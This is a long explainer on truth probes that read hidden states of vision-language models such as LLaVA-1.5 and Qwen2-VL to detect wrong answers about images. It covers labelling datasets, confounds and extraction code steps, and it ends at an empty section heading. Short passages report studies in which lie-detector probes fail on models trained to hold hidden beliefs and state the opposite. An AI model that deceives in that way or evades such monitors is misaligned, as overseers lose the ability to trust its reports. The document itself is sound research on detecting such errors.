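# Truth probing in vision-language models: reading hidden states while a model answers questions about images

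## What is a truth probe, and how does a vision-language model answer a question about an image?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to estimate whether a statement, or an answer the model has given, is true. Researchers developed the method on text-only models and now apply it to vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input and answer in text. Probes could help detect errors that readers can't spot from the wording of an answer. VLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they describe things that the image does not support, and these descriptions are as fluent as accurate ones.

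Suppose someone gives a VLM a photograph of a park and asks, "Is there a dog in the picture?" The model might answer "Yes" when the photograph contains a dog, but also when it contains only the grass, benches and people that often appear with dogs in photographs. The model's computation may differ between the two cases, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record it. A truth probe uses that recording to try to tell the correct "Yes" from the incorrect one.

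### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, an attention step moves information from some tokens' vectors into others', and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. At the end of the stack, an output layer turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

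The simplest probe is linear. Given a hidden state **h**, it computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **w** is a list of weights as long as **h**, *b* is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* on examples with known labels, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The weights have a geometric meaning: **w** points in some direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state along it raises the probe's score. If true and false examples separate along such a direction, researchers speak of a truth direction. There are other ways to find one, among them contrast-consistent search, which does without truth labels.

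### The text-only origins

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) offered a reason why a model that only predicts the next token might keep an internal record of whether the last sentence was true. The record would help it predict what comes next. For example, a text that has just said the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, whereas one that has said the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets.

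To look for that record, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and fed them to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7B. They took hidden states from five of the 32 layers, trained a classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% on OPT and 83% on Llama-2, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT to judge the statements, with labelled examples from the same topic, gave about 54%. Using the same classifier on vectors from BERT, an older language model, also gave about 54%, so the wording alone probably didn't reveal the labels.

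The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT generated itself, and they show why accuracy can be a poor measure of a probe. With hidden states from the last layer, accuracy was only 62%. The classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true, when slightly under half were. Much of the problem was the cut-off for labelling a sentence true. When Azaria and Mitchell raised it from 0.5 to about 0.87, a value they chose on a held-back part of the data, accuracy rose to 71%.

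AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a measure that needs no cut-off. For a detector of wrong answers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a VLM answers the dog question for 100 photographs and gets 20 wrong. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 scores the wrong answer higher in 1,200 of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect separation, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score right answers higher. A probe that scores truth instead of error gets the same AUROC if we count the pairs in which the true item scores higher. On OPT's own sentences, the last-layer classifier had an AUROC of 0.76, much better than its 62% accuracy would suggest.

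In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each attention head in LLaMA-7B. Heads are the many parallel channels through which attention runs in each layer. The training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Many heads gave probes no better than chance, but the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then pushed the outputs of the most truth-related heads along the truthful direction while a related model, Alpaca, wrote its answers. The share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. They also reported a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of the probes and that of the model's own answers. This gap somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because judging whether a supplied answer is true is easier than producing a true one.

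Both studies left open whether the probes had found truth or something that usually goes with it, such as plausible wording. Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed the experiments in *The Geometry of Truth* to address this question. They used plain statements ("The city of Hanoi is in Poland") and included sets in which truth and plausibility diverge. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sets. In the larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, even though the two subjects have little in common except that their statements are true or false.

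Marks and Tegmark also found their direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. To test whether this direction affected the model's output, they added it to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full conversion. In Llama-2-13B, the difference of averages scored 0.85. A direction fitted to the same data by logistic regression, the standard training method for linear probes, scored 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. High accuracy therefore shows that true and false examples can be told apart along a direction, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the model's output depends on it.

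### The trouble with "not"

Within months of the first results, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) challenged them in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably picked up some feature that matches truth in the training set but stops matching it almost immediately outside that set.

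Accuracy below 50% is odder than failure, because a probe with no information at all would score 50%. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a structure that accounts for it. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

**h** ≈ **μ** + τ**t**<sub>G</sub> + τ*p***t**<sub>P</sub>

where **μ** is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. There are two directions here. The first, **t**<sub>G</sub>, points from false to true in every case. The second, **t**<sub>P</sub>, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

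Going from false to true shifts the hidden state by 2(**t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>) in affirmative statements and by 2(**t**<sub>G</sub> − **t**<sub>P</sub>) in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn a direction close to **t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>. Projected onto that direction, the shift for negated statements is 2(|**t**<sub>G</sub>|² − |**t**<sub>P</sub>|²). When **t**<sub>P</sub> is longer than **t**<sub>G</sub>, this is negative, so the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones and scores below chance on them. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate **t**<sub>G</sub>, which separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled.

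How well this fix works depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the other models fell in between, roughly in order of capability. The result matters for images because the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two VLMs described below, descends from Llama-2-7B. Bao and colleagues also showed that the probes depend on what the model learned in training. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

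Negation is one case of a wider problem with transfer. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA. It scored 82% on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%.

The most recent tests are harder still. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared lie detectors on 31 open models and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lying. The two probes it tested did much worse on 13 models that had learned hidden beliefs in training and stated the opposite. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed to flag the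 falsehoods.

Most of this work concerns facts that a model absorbed in training. Azaria and Mitchell explicitly set aside errors in which the output conflicts with a particular input, such as an article the model was meant to summarise. A wrong answer about a photograph is an error of this kind. "There is a dog in the picture" is true or false only with respect to a particular picture, so a probe for VLMs can work only if information from the image reaches the hidden state that the probe takes as input.

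### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL work in the same basic way. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the format of the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. Each converted vector, called an image token, represents one patch of the image.

The first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, made the conversion with a single matrix multiplication. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution and added training data, and named the result LLaVA-1.5. The park photograph takes the following route through the 7B version, so named for its roughly seven billion parameters:

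1. The software scales and pads the photograph to a square of 336 by 336 pixels.
2. CLIP, a vision encoder whose makers trained it to match images with captions, cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches.
3. CLIP, a network of 24 layers, delivers one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch.
4. The connecting network stretches each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length that the language model uses for words. (In the 13B version the length is 5,120, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) records.)
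5. The 576 image tokens go into the input sequence ahead of "Is there a dog in the picture?"

The language model at the end of this pipeline is Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). Vicuna's 7B version has 32 layers.

Scaling every image to a fixed square can lose detail. If the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the dog takes up 80 of them, scaling leaves the dog less than 7 pixels wide, or half a patch. Qwen2-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, avoids much of this loss by letting the number of image tokens vary with the size of the image. Its vision encoder also works on 14-pixel patches, but the connecting network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-VL*). A 224-pixel square thus gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches and 64 tokens, or 66 with a marker at each end of the image. Not counting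 the markers, a 336-pixel square gives 144 tokens, a quarter of LLaVA's 576, and a photograph of 1,120 by 840 pixels gives 1,200.

The extra tokens help mainly on questions that depend on detail in the image. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B with the same number of tokens for every image. Raising that number from 64 to 576 increased the model's score on InfoVQA, a test of reading dense infographics, from 28.9 to 65.7. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, the score rose from 56.5 to 65.9. On MMMU, a set of college-level problems, it hardly changed.

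The dimensions of Qwen2.5, the next generation, are a guide to the language model's own, because the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that the standard Qwen2.5 models keep the Qwen2 architecture. It lists 28 layers for the 7B model, and *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives the length of that model's hidden states as 3,584. The two generations' 7B models also have the same parameter count, about 7.6 billion.

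| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP ViT-L, 24 layers | vision transformer with 675 million parameters |
| Image size | fixed at 336 × 336 pixels | variable |
| Patches per image token | 1 | 4 |
| Image tokens for a 336 × 336 image | 576 | 144, plus 2 markers |
| Language model | Vicuna 1.5, from Llama 2 | Qwen2 |
| Layers in the language model | 32 | 28 |
| Length of a hidden state | 4,096 | 3,584 |

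Training also affects the answer to the dog question. According to Liu and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 paper, the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data contained few of them. For LLaVA-1.5, they added standard question-answering datasets and an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are present in an image, the 7B model's score on the hardest subset rose from 70.1 to 84.2. A wrong "Yes" from a model of this family may therefore come partly from a bias toward "yes", and not necessarily from the vision encoder's output.

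### What each token can draw on

The language model uses causal attention, which means that a token's hidden state at one layer can take in information from that token and earlier ones at the layer below, but not from later ones. This restriction lets the model write text from left to right. The Llama family uses causal attention, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that Qwen2 does too. In "Is there a dog in the picture?", the hidden states at "dog" can draw on "Is there a" and on any image tokens placed before the question, but not on "picture".

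When the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image tokens are the same whatever the question is, because the language model lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model can therefore combine the image with the question only at the question and answer tokens, which affects the choice of token to probe. The vision encoder has no such left-to-right restriction, so each patch's vector already contains information from the rest of the image when it enters the language model.

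The order of image and question is a convention of the prompt, and users can change it. Wang and colleagues show one training format in which two pictures come before the question about them, while a question about a video comes before the video in the same conversation. When the question comes first, the visual tokens could draw on it from the first layer onwards, so results from image-first prompts may not apply to question-first prompts.

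A typical probe uses only one of the many hidden states a model produces in a single run. When LLaVA-1.5-7B processes the park photograph, the 576 image tokens alone produce 18,432 hidden states across its 32 layers, or about 75 million numbers.

### The logit lens

Another method, the logit lens, inspects a hidden state without training anything. The output layer normally receives only the final layer's hidden state, but it can process one from any layer because all hidden states in the language model have the same length. Applying it to an intermediate hidden state shows which words the model would score highest if the computation stopped there. The method is named after logits, the raw scores that the output layer assigns to words before converting them into probabilities. Marks and Tegmark used it in their text experiments. When a prompt ended in "This statement is:", they applied the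 output layer to a group of influential hidden states at the end of the prompt and found that words such as "true" and "TRUE" scored highest.

For the dog question, we can take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and follow the scores of "Yes" and "No" from layer to layer. If "No" leads at layer 20 but "Yes" comes out at layer 32, the later layers have reversed the order. The logit lens and a probe can disagree because a probe can use any direction that separates its labelled examples, including directions that correspond to no word, while the logit lens is limited to the directions that the output layer uses for its vocabulary. An unhelpful list of words from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Results at the image tokens call for more caution, because the output layer has had little training there. When pre-training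 Qwen2-VL, Wang and colleagues computed the loss on text tokens only.

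## What counts as a true answer about an image, and how are examples labelled?

A probe learns to predict whatever its training labels record, and researchers have used "truthfulness" for four different kinds of label. Suppose the photograph of the park contains no dog, and the model correctly answers "No" when asked if there is one.

| Target | What the label records | Label in this case |
|---|---|---|
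| Supplied statement | Does "There is a dog in the picture" fit the image? | no |
| Own answer | Is the model's answer correct? | yes |
| Object presence | Is there a dog in the image? | no |
| Image dependence | Did the answer depend on the image? | no, if the model would also answer "No" to a blank image |

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the first target. The researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 and other VLMs an image, a question and an answer that was either right or hallucinated, and trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell the two apart at the last token of the answer. Because the researchers supplied the answers, the same labels work for every model. However, some of the wrong answers may be ones that a given model would never produce, so a high score doesn't show that the probe would catch the model's own errors. Labelling a model's own answers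 avoids this problem, but researchers have to make new labels for each model, because one model may get a question right that another gets wrong.

Whether an image contains a dog depends only on the image, but whether the model is right about it also depends on the model's answer. Even a perfect probe for dogs therefore can't detect the model's errors unless its output is compared with that answer. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), researchers trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL 8B to predict the right answers to questions about diagrams. The model's own answers about the direction of the diagrams' edges were correct at a rate near chance. A probe that recovered edge direction would be detecting the diagram's content, not whether the model answered correctly.

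Whether an answer is correct also doesn't show whether the model used the image. A model may correctly answer that a street scene contains a person just because most street scenes do. It may also use the image and still be wrong, for instance if it mistakes a distant goat for a dog.

Even a probe for a single target may not transfer between tasks, as happened with the text-only probes trained on TruthfulQA. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Orgad and colleagues concluded from such failures that language models encode several notions of truthfulness.

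### Mistakes, lies and unverifiable claims

None of the four labels separates a mistake from a lie. A wrong answer is a mistake if the right information never reached the model's hidden states, or if it did and the model failed to use it. To lie, a model would have to represent the right answer and give a different one in order to mislead. *Correctness Is a Direction* cites work by Burns and colleagues in which text-only models represented the facts even when they generated wrong answers. That pattern alone doesn't establish lying, because a strong bias toward "yes" could also produce it. A study of lies needs separate evidence of what the model represents, such as its answer to the same question before it was told to answer falsely. The datasets described below record only whether a text matches an image, so probes trained on them can at best detect errors.

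Some claims also have no clear label. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that the image rules out from objects it can't verify. If a caption mentions a dog behind a hedge, the photograph may neither confirm nor rule out the dog. With only two labels, the claim must be marked true or false, and the label may differ between datasets.

### Yes/no questions: POPE

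Many studies take their labels from POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. They picked 500 images and wrote six questions for each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three ask about objects that the annotators marked, so the right answer is "yes". The other three ask about objects that they didn't mark, and there are three ways of choosing these:

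- Random negatives are any unmarked objects.
- Popular negatives are the unmarked objects that appear most often in the whole collection.
- Adversarial negatives are the unmarked objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image. For a desk with a laptop and a mouse, this might be a keyboard.

Each version has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, was 88.7% accurate on the random version, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. The "yes" questions are the same in all three, so nearly all the additional errors are wrong "yes" answers. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions. Whether its answer is correct therefore depends almost entirely on whether the object is present, so a probe trained on its errors in effect detects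 the object's presence.

The labels contain errors, mostly in questions labelled "yes". Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-label all 500 images. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Typical cases were a scooter marked as a motorcycle and a person in the background whom the annotators had missed. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous questions reduced InternVL2.5-26B's wrong "no" answers from 98 to 12. A probe trained on the original labels would therefore have learned to recognise wrong "no" answers mostly from examples that were right or debatable.

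POPE covers only whether objects are present. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes, and some of its negative examples use an attribute of another object in the same image. If a brown dog is chasing a red ball, the question might be "Is the dog red?" A model can't answer this correctly just by detecting red somewhere in the image.

### Captions: CHAIR

Labels for free descriptions usually come from CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. The program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 MSCOCO objects, so "player" counts as a person. It then checks each object against both the annotators' marks and captions that people wrote for the same image. Both sources are needed because the annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, and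 people writing captions leave out much of what they see. An object in neither source counts as hallucinated.

CHAIR was designed to measure the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, but it also labels each mention as hallucinated or not. *MetaToken* (2024) uses these labels to train a hallucination detector. The CHAIR score depends heavily on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption" of each image, 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description".

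String matching ignores context, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, list the errors that result:

- CHAIR treats the colour orange as a fruit.
- If a caption of an empty park calls it a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR counts the people as hallucinated.
- It counts a cat if the caption quotes the word from a T-shirt.
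- If the image shows one person and the caption describes two, CHAIR finds no error.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 remove words that didn't refer to objects in the image. This eliminated 10% to 15% of the objects for three of their six main models, but the detectors' relative performance stayed roughly the same. The filter can't help with objects outside the 80 categories. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes an alternative, ALOHa, which uses a language model to extract objects from a caption, then compares them by meaning with reference objects.

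### Human corrections and language-model judges

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to rewrite only the hallucinated parts of a model's answers to about 1,400 prompts. On average, a corrected answer had 64 words and between two and three changed segments. Objects accounted for only 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes for 10%, so these labels cover many errors that POPE and CHAIR miss.

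Yu and colleagues wanted to train models to hallucinate less, but their design also suits probing. They divide the difference between a better and a worse answer into the quality that matters, superficial features that correlate with it, and random variation in wording. Small edits keep the last two low but don't eliminate them, because a person wrote the corrected segments and a model wrote the originals. A probe might pick up that difference in style.

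Language models can grade answers far more cheaply. The judge typically receives the question, the VLM's answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers agree. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) labels the answers of eight VLMs this way. If a judge works only from text, its labels can be no more reliable than its reference. On the MMHal-Bench benchmark, GPT-4 compared answers with a human response and a list of objects. Yu and colleagues found that it couldn't detect hallucinations reliably because the lists were incomplete, so they used human graders instead.

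### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the answer is true. There are three common ways to build one with images.

Choi and colleagues paired the same image and question with a true answer and a false one, using 2,726 samples from RLHF-V and 10,000 from PhD, a set of questions about images. This rules out the image and the question as explanations for a probe's success, but the answers still differ in wording. If the right answer is "no" to 70% of yes/no questions, a probe can reach 70% accuracy by labelling every "no" true and every "yes" false. In longer answers, the false version may also be more or less plausible than the true one, regardless of what the image shows.

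If **the same statement is paired with two images**, one that makes it true and one that makes it false, a detector that reads only the text scores exactly 0.5. The images can still cause problems, because two photographs of parks differ in much more than a dog, and an edited photograph may contain traces of the editing. A probe might also memorise scenes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazards on construction sites, used 355 pairs of controlled images and kept both images of a pair on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probe was tested on scenes that were new to it. Even with perfect images, a single statement can't separate truth from the presence of an object. "There is a dog in the picture" is true whenever there is a dog, so the set also needs statements such as "There is no dog in the picture".

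Questions in PhD can be paired with a text instead of an image. One question asks whether there is a can in the picture. The photograph contains none, but an accompanying text describes one. The correct answer is "no" for a model that receives the photograph and "yes" for a model that receives only the text, so Choi and colleagues inverted the labels for their text-only version.

Examples can be labelled by swapping captions between images. Take images A and B with captions *a* and *b*. The matching pairs (A, *a*) and (B, *b*) are true, and the swapped pairs (A, *b*) and (B, *a*) are false, so each image and each caption appears once in a true example and once in a false one. If a detector gives each image a score *f* and each caption a score *g*, and adds them, the true examples and the false examples both total *f*(A) + *f*(B) + *g*(*a*) + *g*(*b*). To separate the two groups on average,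 a detector must therefore use the combination of image and caption.

Most random caption swaps are too easy to detect. A probe can detect from the general topic that a caption about a kitchen doesn't fit a photograph of a beach, but it may then fail on a caption whose only error is about a dog. Swapping captions between similar images makes the test harder, but it also makes the swapped caption more likely to be true.

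### The answer-word confound

Yes/no questions have a further problem that can make a useless detector look informative. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 480 right | 20 wrong |
| Object absent | 120 wrong | 380 right |

The model makes 140 errors, and 120 of them are "yes" answers. A detector that flags every "yes" therefore catches 120 of the 140 errors, while also flagging 480 of the 860 correct answers. If ties count as half, its AUROC is

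½ × (1 + 120/140 − 480/860) ≈ 0.65

This detector uses no information about the image or the question. A probe on the model's hidden states can easily do the same, because the states just before and during the answer contain information about which word the model chooses.

Real models produce similar numbers. Flagging every "yes" from InternVL2.5-26B-MPO as wrong gives an AUROC of 0.56 on the random version of POPE and 0.65 on the adversarial one, calculated from Neuhaus and Hein's counts on the original labels. PaliGemma-3B has the opposite bias. On the random version it wrongly answered "no" 340 times and "yes" only 11 times, so flagging every "no" gives an AUROC of 0.70.

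One remedy is to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each answer word. In the example, researchers could keep 120 right and 120 wrong "yes" answers, and 20 right and 20 wrong "no" answers. Flagging every "yes" as an error then gives an AUROC of 0.5. But a probe that detects only whether the object is present can still score well. If it flags every question about an absent object, its AUROC is 0.71 on the original 1,000 questions and 0.86 on the balanced set, because most of the remaining examples are "yes" answers, and a "yes" about an absent object is always wrong.

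It's therefore better to calculate the AUROC separately for each answer word. The object detector scores 1 among the "yes" answers and 0 among the "no" answers, because a "no" is wrong when the object is present. Text-only probes show the same kind of reversal on negated statements. A probe that detects errors should score well above 0.5 in both groups. But with only 20 wrong "no" answers, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of more than 0.1.

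The same precaution applies to captions. If a model is wrong in 40% of its mentions of forks and 5% of its mentions of people, a detector can beat chance using only the object's name. Comparing right and wrong mentions of the same object prevents this.

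## How are hidden states extracted and a probe trained on them?

Hugging Face's free Transformers library runs both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. It can return every hidden state from an ordinary run, so extracting them takes only a few lines of code. Finding the right token and keeping the test data separate from the training data are harder.

Suppose researchers want to predict, just before LLaVA-1.5 answers a POPE question, whether its answer will be right. They can proceed as follows:

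1. Write each question into the model's chat template, with a placeholder for the image.
2. Expand the placeholder into one copy per image token, which makes 576 copies.
3. Let the model answer, always taking the most probable token, and label the answer right or wrong.
4. Run the model once on the prompt alone, with the setting that returns all hidden states.
5. Find the last token of the prompt and save its vector from every layer.
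6. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets, and let each question follow its image.
7. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the training set, and use them to rescale all three sets.
8. Fit one probe per layer on the training set.
9. Pick the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on the validation set.
10. Calculate that probe's AUROC on the test set, once.

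### Preparing the prompt and the image

A chat template is the fixed text that surrounds each turn of a conversation in a model's training data. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* page, a LLaVA-1.5 prompt contains, in order, a label for the user's turn, the image placeholder, a line break, the question, and a label for the assistant's turn that ends in a colon. That colon is the last token of the prompt, and the hidden state there is the question-end state.

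Qwen's model card shows a longer template for Qwen2-VL. It opens with a short system message, puts a marker on each side of the image placeholder, and ends with the word "assistant" and a line break, so the question-end state is at the line break. For both models, the library adds the assistant's label only on request. Without it, the last token belongs to the user's turn, and the probe gets a state from before the model is about to answer.

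Expanding the placeholder shifts the positions of all later tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, one placeholder becomes 576, so a later token at position 20 of the written prompt is at position 595 of the model's input. In Qwen2-VL, the shift depends on the size of the image. Counting from the end of the prompt or looking up positions in the expanded sequence is therefore safer. The image tokens are easy to find in that sequence because they all share a token ID, 32000 in LLaVA-1.5 and 151655 in Qwen2-VL. The library raises an error if the number of placeholders differs from the number of image vectors, but it can't detect that a researcher has saved a hidden state from the wrong position.

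Batching can cause the same mistake because the library pads shorter prompts so that all prompts in a batch have equal length. Hugging Face recommends padding LLaVA's prompts on the left because this makes the generated answers more accurate. Left padding also puts the state from the end of each question in the last position. With right padding, the last position of a shorter prompt contains only padding, and the probe would train on meaningless vectors.

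The image can also change before it reaches the model. According to Hugging Face, its version of LLaVA reproduces the original's output only if the user turns on image padding. Without padding, the software can crop the sides of a wide photograph. If this removes the dog, the label remains "present" even though the dog is not in the image the model receives.

For Qwen2-VL, the main choice is the limit on image tokens. Qwen gives a default range of 4 to 16,384 per image. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, rounded to multiples of 28, becomes 143 × 107 = 15,301 tokens. The library's Qwen2-VL page lists a default limit equivalent to 1,280 tokens, which would shrink the same photograph to about 8% of its pixels. A small object may be recognisable at one setting but not at the other, so researchers should set the limit themselves and report it.

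### Finding the right hidden state

The library returns one more array of hidden states than the model has layers. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the extra array is at index 0 and contains the embedding output, the vectors that enter the first layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore returns 33 arrays and Qwen2-VL-7B returns 29. Index 20 is the output of the 20th layer, but some programs number layers from zero and call it layer 19, so layer numbers from different papers may be off by one.

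Index 0 is useful for checking the code. At the colon that ends LLaVA-1.5's prompt, it contains the same vector for every image and question, because no attention step has run yet. A probe trained on it must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and any other result means the code saved the wrong position. At the "Yes" or "No" of an answer, index 0 encodes only which word it is, so a probe trained there measures how well the answer word alone predicts errors.

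Researchers also need to check whether the last array has already been normalised, or rescaled. Both language models normalise the final layer's output before the output layer converts it into scores for words. Hugging Face warns that some models return the last hidden state only after such processing. One of the library's developers, zucchini-nlp, notes that language models return the normalised state, while most vision models return the state from before normalisation. To find out, researchers can apply the output layer to the last array. If the result matches the word scores that the model returned, the array is already normalised. This matters most for the logit lens, which has to normalise the states from earlier layers but would distort the last one by normalising it twice.

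The library also returns an output named "image_hidden_states", which contains the image vectors after the connecting network but before the language model, not the language model's own hidden states. The library's default settings for Wang and colleagues' model list 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, which don't match the 7B version, so the loaded model is the reliable source for these dimensions.

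Running the model in several threads at once can also corrupt the data. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, reported that simultaneous runs of one model had returned "fully random" hidden states, and fixed the fault in February 2026. The developers did not add the fix to version 4 of the library, which some projects still use.

Saving the hidden states for every token is rarely practical. A 600-token LLaVA-1.5 prompt produces 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers per token, or 162 megabytes in total at two bytes per number, so the 3,000 questions in one version of POPE would fill almost 500 gigabytes. Saving only the states at the end of each question takes 0.8 gigabytes.

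### Before, during or after the answer

Researchers can take hidden states before the model answers, while it answers, or while it processes an answer they supply. An answer state is a hidden state at a token of a generated or supplied answer.

| Mode | Input | States to save | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | image and question | question-end state | whether the model's answer will be right |
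| During generation | image and question | answer states, one per generated token | whether the model's answer is right |
| Supplied answer | image, question and a written answer | answer state at the last token | whether the written answer is right |

Extracting hidden states before generation takes only one run of the model on the prompt, and a probe trained on them could stop a wrong answer before a user reads it. The model still has to answer the training questions, because the labels depend on its answers.

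During generation, the library returns hidden states grouped by step and then by layer. The first step covers the whole prompt, and each later step covers one new token, because the library reuses its earlier computations. The question-end state is at the last position of the first step, and the first answer state is in the second step. The final token of the answer may have no hidden state, because the model stopped after choosing it. It's simpler to append the finished answer to the prompt and run the model once more on the whole text. With causal attention, this gives the same states as generation, apart from rounding.

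Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, saved states during generation from three VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each of *T* steps, they took the vector **e**<sub>t</sub> from which the model predicts the next token, and then averaged:

**ē** = (**e**<sub>1</sub> + … + **e**<sub>T</sub>) / *T*

The first vector in this average is the question-end state, which is the only vector if the answer is a single token. Averaging turns answers of any length into vectors of the same size, but it can dilute the signal. If one word in a 60-token answer is false, the state at that word contributes only a sixtieth of the average.

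**With a supplied answer**, researchers write the answer after the assistant's label, run the model once and save the state at the last token, as Choi and colleagues did. For text-only statements, Marks and Tegmark used the state at the full stop, because states at the last word sometimes grouped by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" were close together whether they were true or false. The state at the end of the question is useless in this mode because it comes before the answer, so it is identical for the true and the false answer to the same question.

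### Splitting the data and choosing a layer

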